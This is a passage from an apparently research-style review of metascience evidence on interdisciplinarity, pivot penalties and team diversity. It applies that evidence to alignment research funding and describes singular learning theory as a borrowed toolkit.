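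They also found that methods were more disruptive than theories, averaging 0.032 against 0.013 among papers with at least 500 citations. Leahey and colleagues, who had found a similar difference in a smaller sample, suggest that methods displace others because they transfer easily between uses. That fits the case for importing toolkits. But the index credits the paper that introduced a method, so a later paper that applies it in another field may score poorly.

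### Ten breakthroughs that scientists chose

A 2019 survey produced something close to the list needed to test the strong version of the claim. Twenty scientists from nine disciplines named 190 papers they considered disruptive or developmental, and Li and colleagues later examined the ten disruptive papers with the most nominations. In the table, an atypicality score above zero means the paper has tail novelty.

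| Breakthrough | Its most-cited reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick, structure of DNA (1953) | Pauling and Corey, triple helix | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Mandelbrot, fractal coastlines (1967) | Steinhaus, length and area | 0.95 | −4.68 |
| Lorenz, chaos (1963) | Rayleigh, convection | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Turing, computable numbers (1936) | Gödel, incompleteness theorems | 0.71 | −13.75 |
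| Watts and Strogatz, small-world networks (1998) | Milgram, small-world experiment | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Vaswani and colleagues, the Transformer (2017) | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, long short-term memory | 0.46 | not scored |
| Blei and colleagues, topic modelling (2003) | Nigam and colleagues, text classification | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Wynn, arithmetic in infants (1992) | Starkey and Cooper, number perception in infants | 0.36 | −3.12 |
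| Kirkpatrick and colleagues, simulated annealing (1983) | Metropolis and colleagues, computer simulation in physics | 0.29 | 17.36 |
| Nash, non-cooperative games (1951) | Von Neumann and Morgenstern, game theory | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Four of the nine papers with an atypicality score have no tail novelty, which is evidence against the strong version of the claim. Turing's paper is the clearest case. It laid the foundations of computer science by reworking a problem logicians already cared about, and it has only seven references, all to mainstream mathematics and logic.

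However, the table does not show that breakthroughs are unusually conventional. Five of the nine have tail novelty, a slightly higher share than among papers in general, although three of those five have scores close to zero. All nine are less conventional than the average highly cited paper, which scores about −48 for methods and −40 for theories.

Two of the ten look very much like distant imports. Watts and Strogatz used a mathematical model of networks to explain a phenomenon that the psychologist Stanley Milgram had studied by experiment, and their paper's atypicality score is in the top 1% of all papers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned a method that physicists used to simulate matter into a general way to solve optimisation problems. Li and colleagues count both as displacement, so their own cases show that a distant import can displace a dominant idea.

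The high disruption scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the interviewers had asked scientists for disruptive papers. If they had asked for the most important ones, the scientists might well have named work like the first observation of Bose–Einstein condensation, which won a Nobel prize. Theorists had predicted this state of matter about 70 years earlier, and the interviewers used the observation as their example of a developmental paper.

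### Patents, prizes and the deaths of eminent scientists

Two older studies summarised by Li and colleagues also favour insiders. Kaplan and Vakili (2015) analysed the text of 2,384 US nanotechnology patents to find those that started a new topic. The topic-starting patents came more often from inventors who searched within one domain than from those who combined distant ones. Fontana and colleagues (2020) tested two measures of novelty on 230,000 physics papers from 1985 to 2005, one based on atypical journal pairs and the other on first-time combinations. Both measures were strongly related to interdisciplinarity but not to recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel-winning papers. Together with the Nobel result from Shi and Evans, this suggests that crossing fields predicts citations better than it predicts prizes.

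The case for outsiders often relies on lists of successes. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* selects, from about 200 winners of five awards in computing and neuroscience, the 18 whose prize citations connect AI with brain science, and finds that 14 of them had at least partly interdisciplinary training. But people who won a prize for connecting two fields are very likely to have studied more than one, so the count cannot show that outsiders make more breakthroughs. The essay also uses "outsider" loosely, counting Albert Einstein as one because he worked in a patent office, although he had recently graduated and was writing about physics.

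Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) provide stronger evidence by studying what happens after an eminent scientist dies. According to Works in Progress, the scientist's collaborators then publish less, while other researchers publish more and their work becomes more likely to be highly cited. Because a death can change who works on a subject without changing the subject itself, this comparison is closer to an experiment than a correlation between published papers is. It suggests that established groups had been keeping good work out, whether or not they meant to. But the newcomers are defined only as people who had not worked with the scientist. Many may have come from a neighbouring specialty, so the finding supports keeping a field open more than recruiting from distant ones.

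### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

An outsider can replace a field's dominant idea while citing only that field's journals. Works in Progress presents Francis Crick as an outsider who brought ways of thinking from physics to biology. Li and colleagues present the discovery of DNA's structure as displacement within a topic, because Watson and Crick's double helix replaced another proposed structure. Both descriptions are accurate, since one is about Crick's training and the other about the problem he helped solve. Shi and Evans similarly describe an expedition as a surprising approach to a problem that the new audience already knows.

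Shi and Evans found that scientists strongly prefer to cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in. A newcomer who does the same will look like an insider to anyone who measures atypicality by citations. An outsider who cites mainly their home field can look like an insider too. Li and colleagues treat Barabási and Albert's 1999 model of networks as a breakthrough from within because it cites mainly physics journals. But mathematicians and social scientists had studied networks for decades, so the model may instead be a case of physicists bringing their own tools to someone else's problem.

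The two studies' results still differ for papers that cite an unusual mix of journals. These papers were more often hits in one study and less disruptive in the other. Both results can be true, because a paper can attract many citations without displacing earlier work. Li and colleagues give the example of GPS, which combines Einstein's theory of relativity with satellite navigation. GPS put relativity to a new use without replacing the theory. A funder of alignment research would be very happy with a result like that, so low disruption is a weak argument against a borrowed toolkit.

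The index also has technical problems. Petersen and colleagues argue that growing reference lists bias it, and Bornmann and Tekles found that a paper's score depends on how many years of citations one counts. If a database has lost a paper's references, j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues blame such errors for much of the reported decline in disruptive science. Even with accurate data, the index measures only which papers later authors cite, not whether they still accept the earlier work, so Turing's paper has a high score although logicians still accept Gödel's theorems.

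Citation counts are also hard to compare across fields, because citation habits differ so much. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) describes a study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had fewer citations than core physics programmes. The gap shrank when the researchers used relative measures of impact.

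### A young field with little to displace

Alignment has only a few dominant ideas that a new one could displace, and RLHF is one of them. Li and colleagues argue that a new idea displaces an old one when it does the same job better, so a replacement for RLHF would have to turn human judgements into good behaviour more reliably. Their evidence suggests that whoever finds it will know RLHF's failures in detail, though the method itself could come from another field, as simulated annealing did.

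Nobody has an accepted method for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, so a new method would have little to displace. The evidence on expeditions is more relevant, but it comes from biomedicine and physics, where a newcomer can usually find out what the open problems are. Alignment researchers still disagree about what theirs are, so an outsider may need an insider's help to choose a problem before the toolkit is useful.

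Disruption scores would also be a poor way to judge the results. Li and colleagues show that the index is roughly d / (1 + b), where d is the score a paper would get without counting the papers that cite only its references, and b is the number of citations to its most-cited reference divided by the number to the paper itself. An alignment paper may well cite the Transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models and has tens of thousands of citations. Suppose the alignment paper has 500 citations, the Transformer paper has 50,000, and d is 0.5. Then b is 100 and the score is about 0.005, even if the alignment paper has changed how people work on alignment.

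The patent data may be the best guide to fields with weak disciplinary boundaries, because inventors cite distant technologies at least as readily as nearby ones and patent examiners do not enforce such boundaries. Shi and Evans found no significant link between expeditions and hits among patents, and they think this is because long expeditions are too common there to stand out. Alignment is a young field, so many of its researchers probably trained in something else. If so, a funder would learn little from knowing that an applicant comes from a distant field, and would have to ask what the applicant's toolkit can do for a particular problem.

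## What does crossing fields cost researchers and teams?

When researchers move away from their earlier work, their new papers usually attract fewer citations, and the loss grows with the distance. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this loss, which they call the pivot penalty, in 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. Their results count strongly against expecting outsiders to produce breakthroughs just by entering a new field. Teams may be able to avoid much of the penalty, because a paper can combine distant fields without any of its authors moving very far. This could also reconcile the penalty with the seemingly contradictory finding that papers with unusual combinations attract more citations.

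### How far has a researcher moved?

Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author cited in the previous three years. Let u list how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and let v do the same for the new paper. Then:

pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites journal A 12 times and journal C 16 times. The similarity is (30 × 12) / (50 × 20) = 0.36, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one that cites only new journals scores 1. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' scores. For patents, they use technology codes instead of journals.

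Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot scores. One had worked on a MERS coronavirus in camels and then studied how to isolate the new coronavirus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled where crimes cluster in cities and then wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. The third comes closest to being an outsider with a toolkit, since methods for modelling crime can also apply to the spread of disease.

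### How large is the penalty?

A hit here is a paper in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. In the 2024 preprint of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%. Papers with larger pivots were less likely to be hits in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers, and this relationship became steeper in 88% of fields between 1970 and 2019.

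Hill and colleagues think the growing penalty fits a general trend towards specialisation. As each field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that this part of the penalty is reasonable, because a cell biologist who wants to study linguistics should learn its history and methods first.

A low average for outsiders might be acceptable if it came with a better chance of a very large success. Wang and colleagues found something like this for papers with first-ever combinations of journals, but Hill and colleagues did not find it for pivots. At cut-offs from the top 10% of papers by citations to the top 0.1%, papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to make the cut. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim if the import has to come from someone who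 has just changed fields, but not against imports by insiders who learn a new method.

Papers with large pivots are also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were published within five years. If the 2.2% hit rate applies to the published ones, about 1.5% of all preprints with the largest pivots become hits.

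Unpublished failures can't fully explain why expeditions did so well in the study by Shi and Evans, because Hill and colleagues find a penalty among published papers too. The two studies also measure distance differently. Shi and Evans looked at where a paper appeared, while Hill and colleagues looked at the literature it cites. A cell biologist's paper in *Nature* could count as an expedition but still be a small pivot if it cited the usual cell biology journals.

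### Does pivoting cause the loss?

Because researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher. In 3.7 million records from 2005 to 2010, a full pivot was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point lower chance of a hit across all researchers, but only a 4.1-point lower chance among papers by the same researcher. So a little under half of the raw gap in these records seems to come from differences between researchers.

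Readers in a new field may also ignore researchers they don't know. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, where the audience is roughly constant, the gap shrank by a further quarter, to 3.1 points. Lack of reputation therefore seems to explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

For a test closer to an experiment, the researchers studied how retractions affected scientists who had been building on the retracted papers. They followed 18,505 authors who had cited such a paper at least twice before its retraction, and compared them with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 and its hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, relative to the comparison group.

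This suggests that pivoting lowers impact, but the fall seems too large for pivoting alone to explain. If the extra pivoting caused all of it, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by about 19 percentage points, more than four times the estimate from comparing researchers' own papers. A smaller test looked at 843 authors who had repeatedly cited psychology studies that later failed to replicate. Their average pivot size rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. By the same reasoning, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Losing a result they relied on probably harms researchers' later work even if they don't change direction. People who are forced to pivot may also do worse than people who choose to.

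### A topic in high demand

Researchers from every field turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, and by May 2020 it was the subject of 4.5% of all new scientific papers. Those papers had a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. Recent papers had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by the share of its journal's past papers that became hits.

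COVID-19 papers appeared in much better journals than other papers with pivots of the same size. But among COVID-19 papers, those with larger pivots still appeared in worse journals, which canceled much of the benefit of choosing a popular topic. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in worse journals, on average, than papers on other topics with median or smaller pivots.

Among COVID-19 papers, though, larger pivots went with worse placement in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of these fields had few COVID-19 papers, so their results may be noisy. An urgent new topic may also leave more room for newcomers because nobody has specialised in it yet. Alignment would share this advantage where its problems are new, but a physicist who takes up interpretability today competes with people who have worked on it for years.

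### Objections to the study

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, evaluated the preprint. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that its one evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the study but raised four concerns. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) lists these as the neglected benefits of pivoting, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

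Hill and colleagues ran checks that address some of these concerns. They repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. They also found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, so slow recognition within a decade doesn't explain the result, though a longer delay might. Changing journal preferences might explain part of the penalty's growth in science, but the penalty also grew in 76% of patent classes, where journals play no part.

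The concern about neglected benefits is harder to answer. A statistical physicist might write a poor first paper on language models that still teaches other researchers a useful method. If they then use it to write better papers, the benefit appears in their citation counts, while the physicist is left with a poorly cited paper. Hill and colleagues also leave open whether researchers who stay in their new field after a failed pivot eventually do better.

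Pivots are also harder to measure in alignment, because many of its researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, and citation databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cites the same conference every year can therefore appear to pivot every year. Hill and colleagues mention this as a likely reason why three small areas of computer science don't show the penalty. The larger areas do show it, but the distances measured there are probably less reliable than in biology or physics.

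### Is it cheaper to move early?

Established researchers have more expertise and reputation to lose, so newcomers might lose less by changing fields. To test this, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large US university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the words in each subject's research abstracts.

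After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the study found that an average pivot was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, against an overall rate of 15%. Among students who enrolled, those who had pivoted also graduated at a rate 10.7% lower, at any given time, than similar students who had not changed subject.

The downsides of changing fields are modest, but the average pivot covers a distance of only 0.305, about the same as from physics to astronomy. Psychology to neuroscience is about twice as far, at 0.64. The study therefore contains less evidence about the distant moves that interest alignment funders.

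Pivoters published as many papers and received as many citations as other students. This is more encouraging for outsiders than the results for established researchers, though admission may have filtered out the weaker pivoters. Pivoters were also no more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort by publications or citations on the main measure. Breakthroughs are much rarer than that, so the result doesn't rule out a few exceptional successes.

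A letter of recommendation from someone in the new field may reduce the admission penalty. On the main measure of distance, the penalty was 74% smaller for applicants who had one. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was on two other measures. The letter may show that the applicant has already learned something about the field, or applicants who can get one may be better prepared.

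Other studies also suggest that specialising helps early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds about 25% more citations per paper for each standard deviation of extra specialisation. The benefit shrinks with experience, but specialisation was not harmful at any career stage studied. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that highly productive scientists switched topics less than others in their first 12 years and more than others later. They point out that early switchers may be leaving areas where they were already struggling, so low productivity may lead to switching rather than result from it.

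### Specialists and generalists after the Soviet collapse

How fast a field moves may also affect how useful breadth is. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili tested this in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019) using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly sped up some areas of mathematics but not others. The country had excellent mathematicians but had stopped them from publishing or collaborating abroad, so its collapse made their results available to everyone else. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet mathematician, Reshetikhin, told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

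Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, leaving out Soviet authors. They used the 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics in a standard classification and calculated each person's breadth before 1990 as:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each subfield)

A mathematician with all their papers in one subfield scores 1 − √1 = 0, and one with half in each of two subfields scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.29. Teodoridis and colleagues classified mathematicians who scored 0 as specialists and the top 10%, who scored above 0.29, as generalists. They left out everyone in between.

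They also measured how exposed each mathematician's subfields were to Soviet work, with integral equations and Fourier analysis the most affected. They treated the most exposed 10% of mathematicians as working in fast-moving areas and the rest as working in slower ones. The table shows how the groups' output changed relative to each other after the collapse. The second column gives more weight to papers with more citations.

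| Comparison after the collapse | Number of papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists, slower areas | −8% | −22% |
| Specialists against generalists, fast areas | +26% | +43% |
| Generalists in fast areas against those in slower areas | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in fast areas against those in slower areas | +5% | +16% |

The figures comparing specialists with generalists in fast areas combine two published estimates. Specialists fell 22% behind generalists in slower areas, and Teodoridis and colleagues report that the gap moved 83% in the specialists' favour in fast areas compared with slower ones. Specialists therefore gained 43% on generalists in fast areas (1.83 × 0.78 = 1.43).

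Generalists' losses account for more of this shift than specialists' gains, perhaps partly because of competition. In fast areas, the number of different collaborators generalists had fell by 33% relative to that of generalists in slower areas, which suggests that other mathematicians found them less useful to work with. The results were the same in Japan, where no Soviet mathematicians are known to have settled, which suggests that they aren't explained by Soviet immigration hurting some groups more than others.

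### Does alignment move too fast for generalists?

Much of alignment resembles the fast-moving areas, because new language models appear every few months and a method that worked on one may need changes for the next. If the result carries over, people who follow these models closely should be better at using new findings than those who split their time between alignment and another field.

Some theoretical problems have changed much less, such as how to judge a debate when an argument has a flaw that nobody can find. The mathematicians' results suggest that breadth is more useful for problems like this, because specialists may already have tried the obvious ideas and there is less new work to keep up with. *Creating, Fast and Slow*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary by one of the study's authors, advises companies to assess honestly how much their area is changing before choosing a mix of specialists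 and generalists. An alignment organisation could do this separately for each research problem.

However, the study's generalists had far narrower expertise than the people alignment funders hope to attract. They were all mathematicians, and someone who published equally in two branches of pure mathematics was close to qualifying. A biologist moving into alignment has much more to learn than a mathematician taking up a second branch. The study also measured breadth before the collapse, so it shows how existing generalists coped with a shock but not what happens to people who choose to become generalists.

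The Soviet results were a kind of import, because they were new to mathematicians elsewhere. Specialists in the subfields they reached used them best. This suggests that bringing a toolkit to alignment's existing specialists may sometimes be enough. But the Soviet work dealt with problems those mathematicians already knew, in language they could read. A toolkit from algebraic geometry would need much more translation before an interpretability researcher could use it.

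### What makes mixed teams hard to run?

A team can combine two fields without anyone having to master both, but its members have to coordinate. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better when researchers clearly divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Researchers on projects with more universities did less of this and produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students.

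Working across universities seems to hinder collaborations more than working across disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler studied 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999, in a paper included in NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Projects led by researchers from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer disciplines, but projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Meeting in person reduced the problem only slightly.

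These results support Sequent's plan to keep its specialists in one organisation. But 62 projects is a small sample, and the researchers reported their own outcomes. They had also already won grants together, so the data would leave out pairs of disciplines whose researchers could not agree on a joint project. A count of disciplines also doesn't measure the distance between them, so physics and chemistry would add as much to the count as physics and linguistics.

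In *Who Collaborates Successfully?* (2008), Cummings and Kiesler found that earlier experience with a collaborator reduced the barriers created by distance and by different disciplines. This is probably because people who have already learned each other's vocabulary don't have to learn it again for their next project.

Repeated collaboration may reduce originality. Another study by Zeng and colleagues, *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research* (2021), found that papers by people who had not worked together before were more original and influenced a wider range of disciplines. Its measure of originality is based on the disruption index, so it shares the weaknesses already described. The two findings could still both be right, since old partners may finish more of what they start, while new partners may be more likely to try something unfamiliar. An organisation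 could get some of both benefits by adding a new specialist to a team that already works well.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, examined how interdisciplinary work affects individual scientists. They studied almost 900 scientists at US research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. Their measure of interdisciplinarity gives more weight to combining distant disciplines than neighbouring ones.

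Leahey and colleagues found that scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary received more citations but published fewer papers. They may publish less because reviewers and readers penalise work that doesn't fit their categories, or because the work takes longer when scientists have to learn unfamiliar ideas and coordinate with people who think differently. The citation advantage suggests that readers value the work once it is published, but the lower output could come from slower research, a harder review process or both.

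This can be consistent with the pivot penalty, because being interdisciplinary is different from changing direction. A scientist who has combined chemistry and computing for ten years cites the same mixture of journals in every paper, so each new paper is a very small pivot. The same scientist would face the penalty if they moved to sociology. Alignment researchers who already combine machine learning with neuroscience may likewise have done most of the necessary learning years ago.

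The loss of output matters more in some careers than in others. A doctoral student who needs several publications to get a job may be unable to take on a slow project, even if the resulting paper would be widely cited. A funder who wants projects that combine fields may need to give them more time than ordinary ones.

### Can a diverse group beat the best individuals?

People often argue for mixed teams by citing Hong and Page's 2004 theorem. According to the theorem, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers will, under certain conditions, do better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers.

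In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible answers, each with a value, and exactly one answer is best. A problem-solver starts from some answer and searches until they can't improve it further. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the answer. Hong and Page assume that:

- no single solver reaches the best answer from every starting point
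- for every answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it
- one kind of solver has a higher average score than all the others

Suppose the possible answers have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can get from 1 or 2 to 3, but no further. Bob can get from 3 to 4, but can't improve on 1 or 2. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.25 and Bob scores (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.75. Ann is the better solver, but adding a second person exactly like her doesn't improve the result, whereas Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

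The theorem extends this to large groups. In a huge pool with many copies of each kind of solver, the top scorers will all be copies of the best one, so a group of them gets stuck wherever that one does. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every kind of solver and therefore reach the best answer.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which they placed 2,000 random values around a circle. Each solver looked for higher values by trying three step lengths between 1 and 12. Ten random solvers did better on average than the ten best, by about two points on a scale of 100.

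In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial, since it compares a group that contains every kind of solver with a group of identical ones. The original statement also had a gap, because group members could move back and forth forever between two equally good answers. The theorem needs an extra condition to prevent this, such as that no two answers have the same value. Thompson also argued that the random groups in the simulations did well because of randomness, not diversity.

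In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page against the last point. Random selection is a way to get a group with different methods, and Singer argues that those differences explain the group's success. This answers the claim about randomness well, but it doesn't make the theorem's assumptions more realistic.

Grim and colleagues tested one of those assumptions in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the original simulations, neighbouring answers have unrelated values, so a method that works well on one problem may do badly on the next. When the team made the values vary more smoothly, skill carried over better between problems, and groups of top performers could beat diverse ones. Whether a diverse group does better therefore depends on how much expertise a problem allows.

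Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful for alignment. The first is that for every wrong answer, someone in the pool can improve it, which is roughly what a supporter of distant imports is trying to prove. The second is that everyone can see which of two answers is better. Alignment researchers often can't agree on that, because they disagree even about the aim. If Bob wants to move the group from 3 to 4 but Ann thinks 4 is worse, they may stop at 3.

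The theorem does make the useful point that a group's ability isn't the sum of its members' abilities. A tenth interpretability researcher with the same training as the other nine may add less than a weaker researcher with a different method. But the theorem can't show which method to look for or whether researchers with different methods will understand each other.

### How can novelty pay if pivots don't?

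A paper can be novel without every author making a large pivot. Suppose a paper on language models has 20 references, 15 to alignment research and 5 to statistical physics. For simplicity, treat each field as a single journal and assume each author's earlier work cited only their own field.

| Who writes the paper? | Average pivot size |
|---|---|
| A physicist alone | 0.68 |
| An alignment researcher alone | 0.05 |
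| Both together | 0.37 |

The paper has the same references in all three cases, so its novelty is the same. Of its 190 pairs of references, 75 join the two fields. If papers rarely cite those fields together, these pairs are far more than the tenth needed for tail novelty. But the physicist working alone has to write for an unfamiliar field, while the alignment researcher working alone only has to learn one new method. If they work together, each can do the part they know.

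Uzzi and colleagues found that papers were most likely to be highly cited when they added a few unusual references to an otherwise conventional list. Hill and colleagues report that when researchers move far from their earlier work, their papers usually have the unusual references but lack the conventional ones. An insider can supply the conventional references. Uzzi and colleagues also found that larger teams used unusual combinations of references more often than solo authors.

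Hill and colleagues estimated the effects of pivot size and novelty at the same time, using about 379,000 papers from 2010 with middling conventionality. Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits, and the association was nearly the same size as when they left novelty out. At a given pivot size, papers with more unusual combinations appear to have been hits more often. So novelty and pivoting seem to have opposite relationships with impact, even though they tend to occur together.

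It is less clear how much a mixed team reduces the penalty. Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new members had more impact overall, but within both kinds of team, papers with larger average pivots still did worse. Averaging also hides differences between members. In the example, the physicist working with the alignment researcher still has a pivot of 0.68, although the team's average is 0.37, and the data don't show whether the paper's penalty matches the physicist's pivot or the average.

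## Which borrowed toolkits have advanced alignment research?

Alignment researchers have borrowed several toolkits from other fields, and at least four are developed enough to judge: singular learning theory, computational mechanics, debate and sparse dictionary learning. Each gave researchers something new to measure or prove. But so far, none has changed how developers train their leading models nearly as much as RLHF, which came mostly from within machine learning.

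These four cases are a small and biased sample, since people still discuss these imports because they produced results. The cases can't show whether importing a toolkit makes a breakthrough more likely, but they can show how far each toolkit got through matching, translation, testing and adoption, and whether alignment researchers could have managed without it.

### Singular learning theory

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. In a large network, many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. Classical statistics assumes that different settings produce different behaviour, and statisticians call models that break this assumption singular. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop a theory of singular models, published as a book in 2009. Murfet, the pure mathematician who joined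 Timaeus, did much to bring the theory into alignment research. He now works at Resolution, formerly Sequent, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which matters less. If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

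| Loss | Range for ε = 0.0001 | Range for ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

The w⁴ valley has a flatter bottom, so many more settings are almost as good as the best one. Redundant parameters also lower the coefficient. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so λ is 1/2 although the model has two parameters. In real networks, the set of best settings can cross itself or come to a point, and we can't read off the exponent directly. Watanabe used a theorem called resolution of singularities, which guarantees new coordinates in which the loss is a product of their powers.

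Bayesian learning assigns each parameter setting a probability given the data. With n training examples, the probability of each equally deep valley is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the valley's coefficient. For a million examples, this factor is 0.001 for the w² valley and 0.032 for the w⁴ valley, so the flatter one is about 32 times as probable. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by λ. Two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, so a theory of which one training favours would be very useful for alignment. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the present to the early days of steam engines, when engineers needed a science of engines to prevent disasters.

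*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that before researchers could apply the theory to language models, they had to define a local version of the coefficient, centred on a network's trained parameters. They estimate it by sampling nearby parameters and averaging the rise in loss. Murfet's group then borrowed another idea, susceptibility, from physics, where it measures how a material's magnetisation responds to an outside magnetic field. A network's susceptibility measures how some aspect of its behaviour would change if a piece of training data got more weight.

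*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse dictionary learning had found.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, took on a practical problem in RLHF. Reward models, the models that score answers, tend to prefer long and heavily formatted ones. The researchers trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair, they calculated:

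χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the loss on part of a test called RM-Bench, ℓ is the loss on that pair and L is the average training loss. Suppose the altered versions that do badly on one training pair also tend to do badly on the hard test questions. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on the hard questions. The researchers reweighted every pair in this way and trained the model again.

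Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions, where the better answer has the plainer style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where style favours the better answer. The new model therefore relied less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed. A rival method that uses sparse dictionary learning gained up to 13.2 points on the hard questions with a different model. The target also came from RM-Bench's own losses, and accuracy on a separate test fell by 1.4 points. Still, this was the first use of the method beyond small models and synthetic tasks, and the weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

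Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who are outside Murfet's group, reported less favorable results for the learning coefficient in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. They disabled the model's 144 components one at a time to rank how much each mattered, then compared that ranking with one based on the learning coefficient. At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

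Ji and colleagues also asked whether the theory adds anything to ordinary curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The two should differ in cases like w⁴, which has no curvature at its minimum. When they kept the parameter changes small enough to leave the model's predictions nearly intact, the extra terms they measured made up only about 0.03% of the estimate. The usual sampling method does detect more than curvature, but it moves each parameter by several times its normal size. Most of what it adds is a trend shared across the whole model, which doesn't reveal what any one component does. Unlike the local measures, however, it did track when the model learned how far back the last open bracket was. The study covers one model and one synthetic task, but it is the closest thing yet to a direct test of what the borrowed theory contributes.

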